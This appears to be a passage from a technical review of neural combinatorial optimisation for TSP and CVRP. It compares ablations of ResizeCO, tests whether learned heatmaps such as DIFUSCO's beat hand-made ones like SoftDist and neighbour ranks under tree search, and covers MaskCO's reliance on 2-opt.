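Real maps are harder for ResizeCO too. With four tours per map, its gap is 1.90% on random maps of 10,000 points and 5.40% on TSPLIB maps of 11,849 to 14,051 points. On public CVRP maps of 7,000 to 15,000 points the gap is 8.64%. Those CVRP maps differ from the training maps in layout, and each vehicle also serves between 21 and 100 customers, compared with about 10 in training.

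### Which part does the work

Davidovitch's group removed one component at a time and measured the gap on TSP:

| Version | 100 → 500 | 500 → 1,000 | 100 → 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.33% | 0.21% | 0.81% |
| No retraining at the target size | 2.71% | 0.77% | 3.23% |
| No training on small maps first | 2.29% | 2.75% | 2.67% |
| Plain transformer | 0.52% | 0.27% | 2.42% |
| No five-edge search | 0.46% | 0.28% | 1.29% |

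Retraining matters most for the two larger jumps in size, where the gap is four to eight times as large without it. For the smallest jump, the gap is just under four times as large. The graph transformer helps more when the target size is further from the starting size. The plain transformer's gap is 1.3 times as large as the graph transformer's for a twofold increase and three times as large for a tenfold increase, although both networks were retrained on 1,000-point maps. Retraining therefore does not make up for a poor starting network, at least within 200,000 training steps.

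The row without small maps is further evidence that some of what a network learns at 100 points is useful at 1,000. A network trained with reinforcement learning on large maps from the start does much worse than one that first learned to solve small maps.

These results do not show that ResizeCO extrapolates, because it retrained at the test size. The heading 100 → 1,000 describes only the solved maps. Before the test, the network also trained on tens of thousands of unsolved 1,000-point maps, which removed the change in point spacing and in the number of items under attention. Only the row without retraining measures size generalisation. In that row, a network with a better architecture and a better local search still has a gap of 3.23% on maps ten times larger than its training maps. A single run that mixed sizes during retraining did nearly as well as separate runs, with gaps of 0.36%,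 0.97% and 4.27% at 500, 1,000 and 10,000 points, but it too had trained on every size in the test.

The distinction matters less in practice, because unsolved maps are easy to generate. Even with training at both sizes, the network's gap at 10,000 points is 2.05%, about ten times its gap at 1,000. Some of the difference may be because the runs at 10,000 points lasted 30,000 steps instead of 150,000 or more.

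### How much the search contributes

Many heatmap solvers follow the network with Monte Carlo tree search. This procedure draws a starting tour from the heatmap, then tries exchanges of several edges, preferring edges with high scores. It raises the scores of edges that led to improvements, and starts again from a new tour when it gets stuck. Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that the networks add little to this search. They replaced the network with a formula, called SoftDist, that gives the edge from i to j the score

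exp(−dᵢⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ/τ)

where d is the distance and τ is the only adjustable number. With the same search, SoftDist had gaps of 1.44%, 2.20% and 3.13% at 500, 1,000 and 10,000 points. It beat three of the four learned heatmaps in the test. The exception was DIFUSCO, with 0.51%, 1.18% and 2.77%. When the group switched to search settings from another paper, a heatmap with the same tiny score for every edge had a gap of 1.06% at 500 points, against DIFUSCO's 0.90%. LKH-3 did far better in the same search time. At 10,000 points its gap was about a third of DIFUSCO's, and at 500 points about a fortieth.

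Xia and colleagues blame the training objective. The networks learn to predict edges separately from the search that uses their predictions, so a heatmap that scores better in training does not necessarily lead to a shorter tour.

*Beyond the Heatmap* extends this work with a fairer comparison. Its starting point is that the search settings suit some heatmaps better than others, and that bad settings can ruin any of them. *Beyond the Heatmap* (2024) therefore tunes the search separately for each heatmap. It also adds a new hand-made one, which scores each edge by how often optimal tours connect a point to its nearest neighbour, its second nearest and so on. More than 94% of the connections go to one of the five nearest. The last column shows what happens at 10,000 points when the heatmap method was trained or fitted on 500:

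| Heatmap | 500 points | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000, fitted on 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66% | 1.16% | 3.79% | |
| SoftDist | 0.43% | 0.80% | 2.94% | 3.90% |
| Neighbour rank | 0.50% | 0.85% | 2.13% | 2.13% |
| DIFUSCO | 0.33% | 0.53% | 2.36% | 5.27% |

On 500-point maps, tuning shrinks DIFUSCO's lead over SoftDist from 0.93 to 0.10 percentage points. DIFUSCO is still the best at 500 and 1,000 points, so its heatmap contains useful information. But at 10,000 points, the search finds shorter tours with no heatmap than with one from the network trained on 500 points.

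The two hand-made heatmaps show why. SoftDist uses distances, and its best τ stays at about a third of the average distance to the nearest neighbour, falling from 0.0066 at 500 points to 0.0018 at 10,000. A τ fitted on 500 points is therefore too large for the bigger map. The other heatmap uses neighbour ranks, which do not depend on spacing, so it loses nothing on the bigger map.

Other studies from 2026 also find that the benefit depends on the search or decoding step that follows the network. Lin and colleagues gave an ant colony search the same budget with and without a heatmap. Heatmaps from four different networks improved the tours the ants built and still helped when local search was added, but the benefit was largest where the network supplied structure that local repair could not recover. In *TSP with Predictions* (2026), greedy decoding of learned heatmaps did not consistently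 beat Christofides' algorithm, but one new decoder did.

MaskCO is a counterexample to the strongest version of the criticism, because hand-written search contributes almost nothing on 1,000-point maps of the kind it trained on. After 320 passes, its gap on these maps is 0.0071% with 2-opt between rebuilds and 0.0110% without 2-opt. The network depends on 2-opt much more on CVRP, where 2-opt also repairs overloaded vehicles. Replacing 2-opt with a decoder that keeps every load legal raises the gap at 500 points from 0.81% to 3.94%.

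ResizeCO answers part of the objection by Xia's group, because its reward is the tour length after local search. Its ablation also shows that the heatmap matters: the same five-edge search leaves a gap of 3.23% with the heatmap from before retraining and 0.81% with the retrained one. The experiments do not test that search with a neighbour-rank heatmap, which would be harder to beat on 10,000-point maps.
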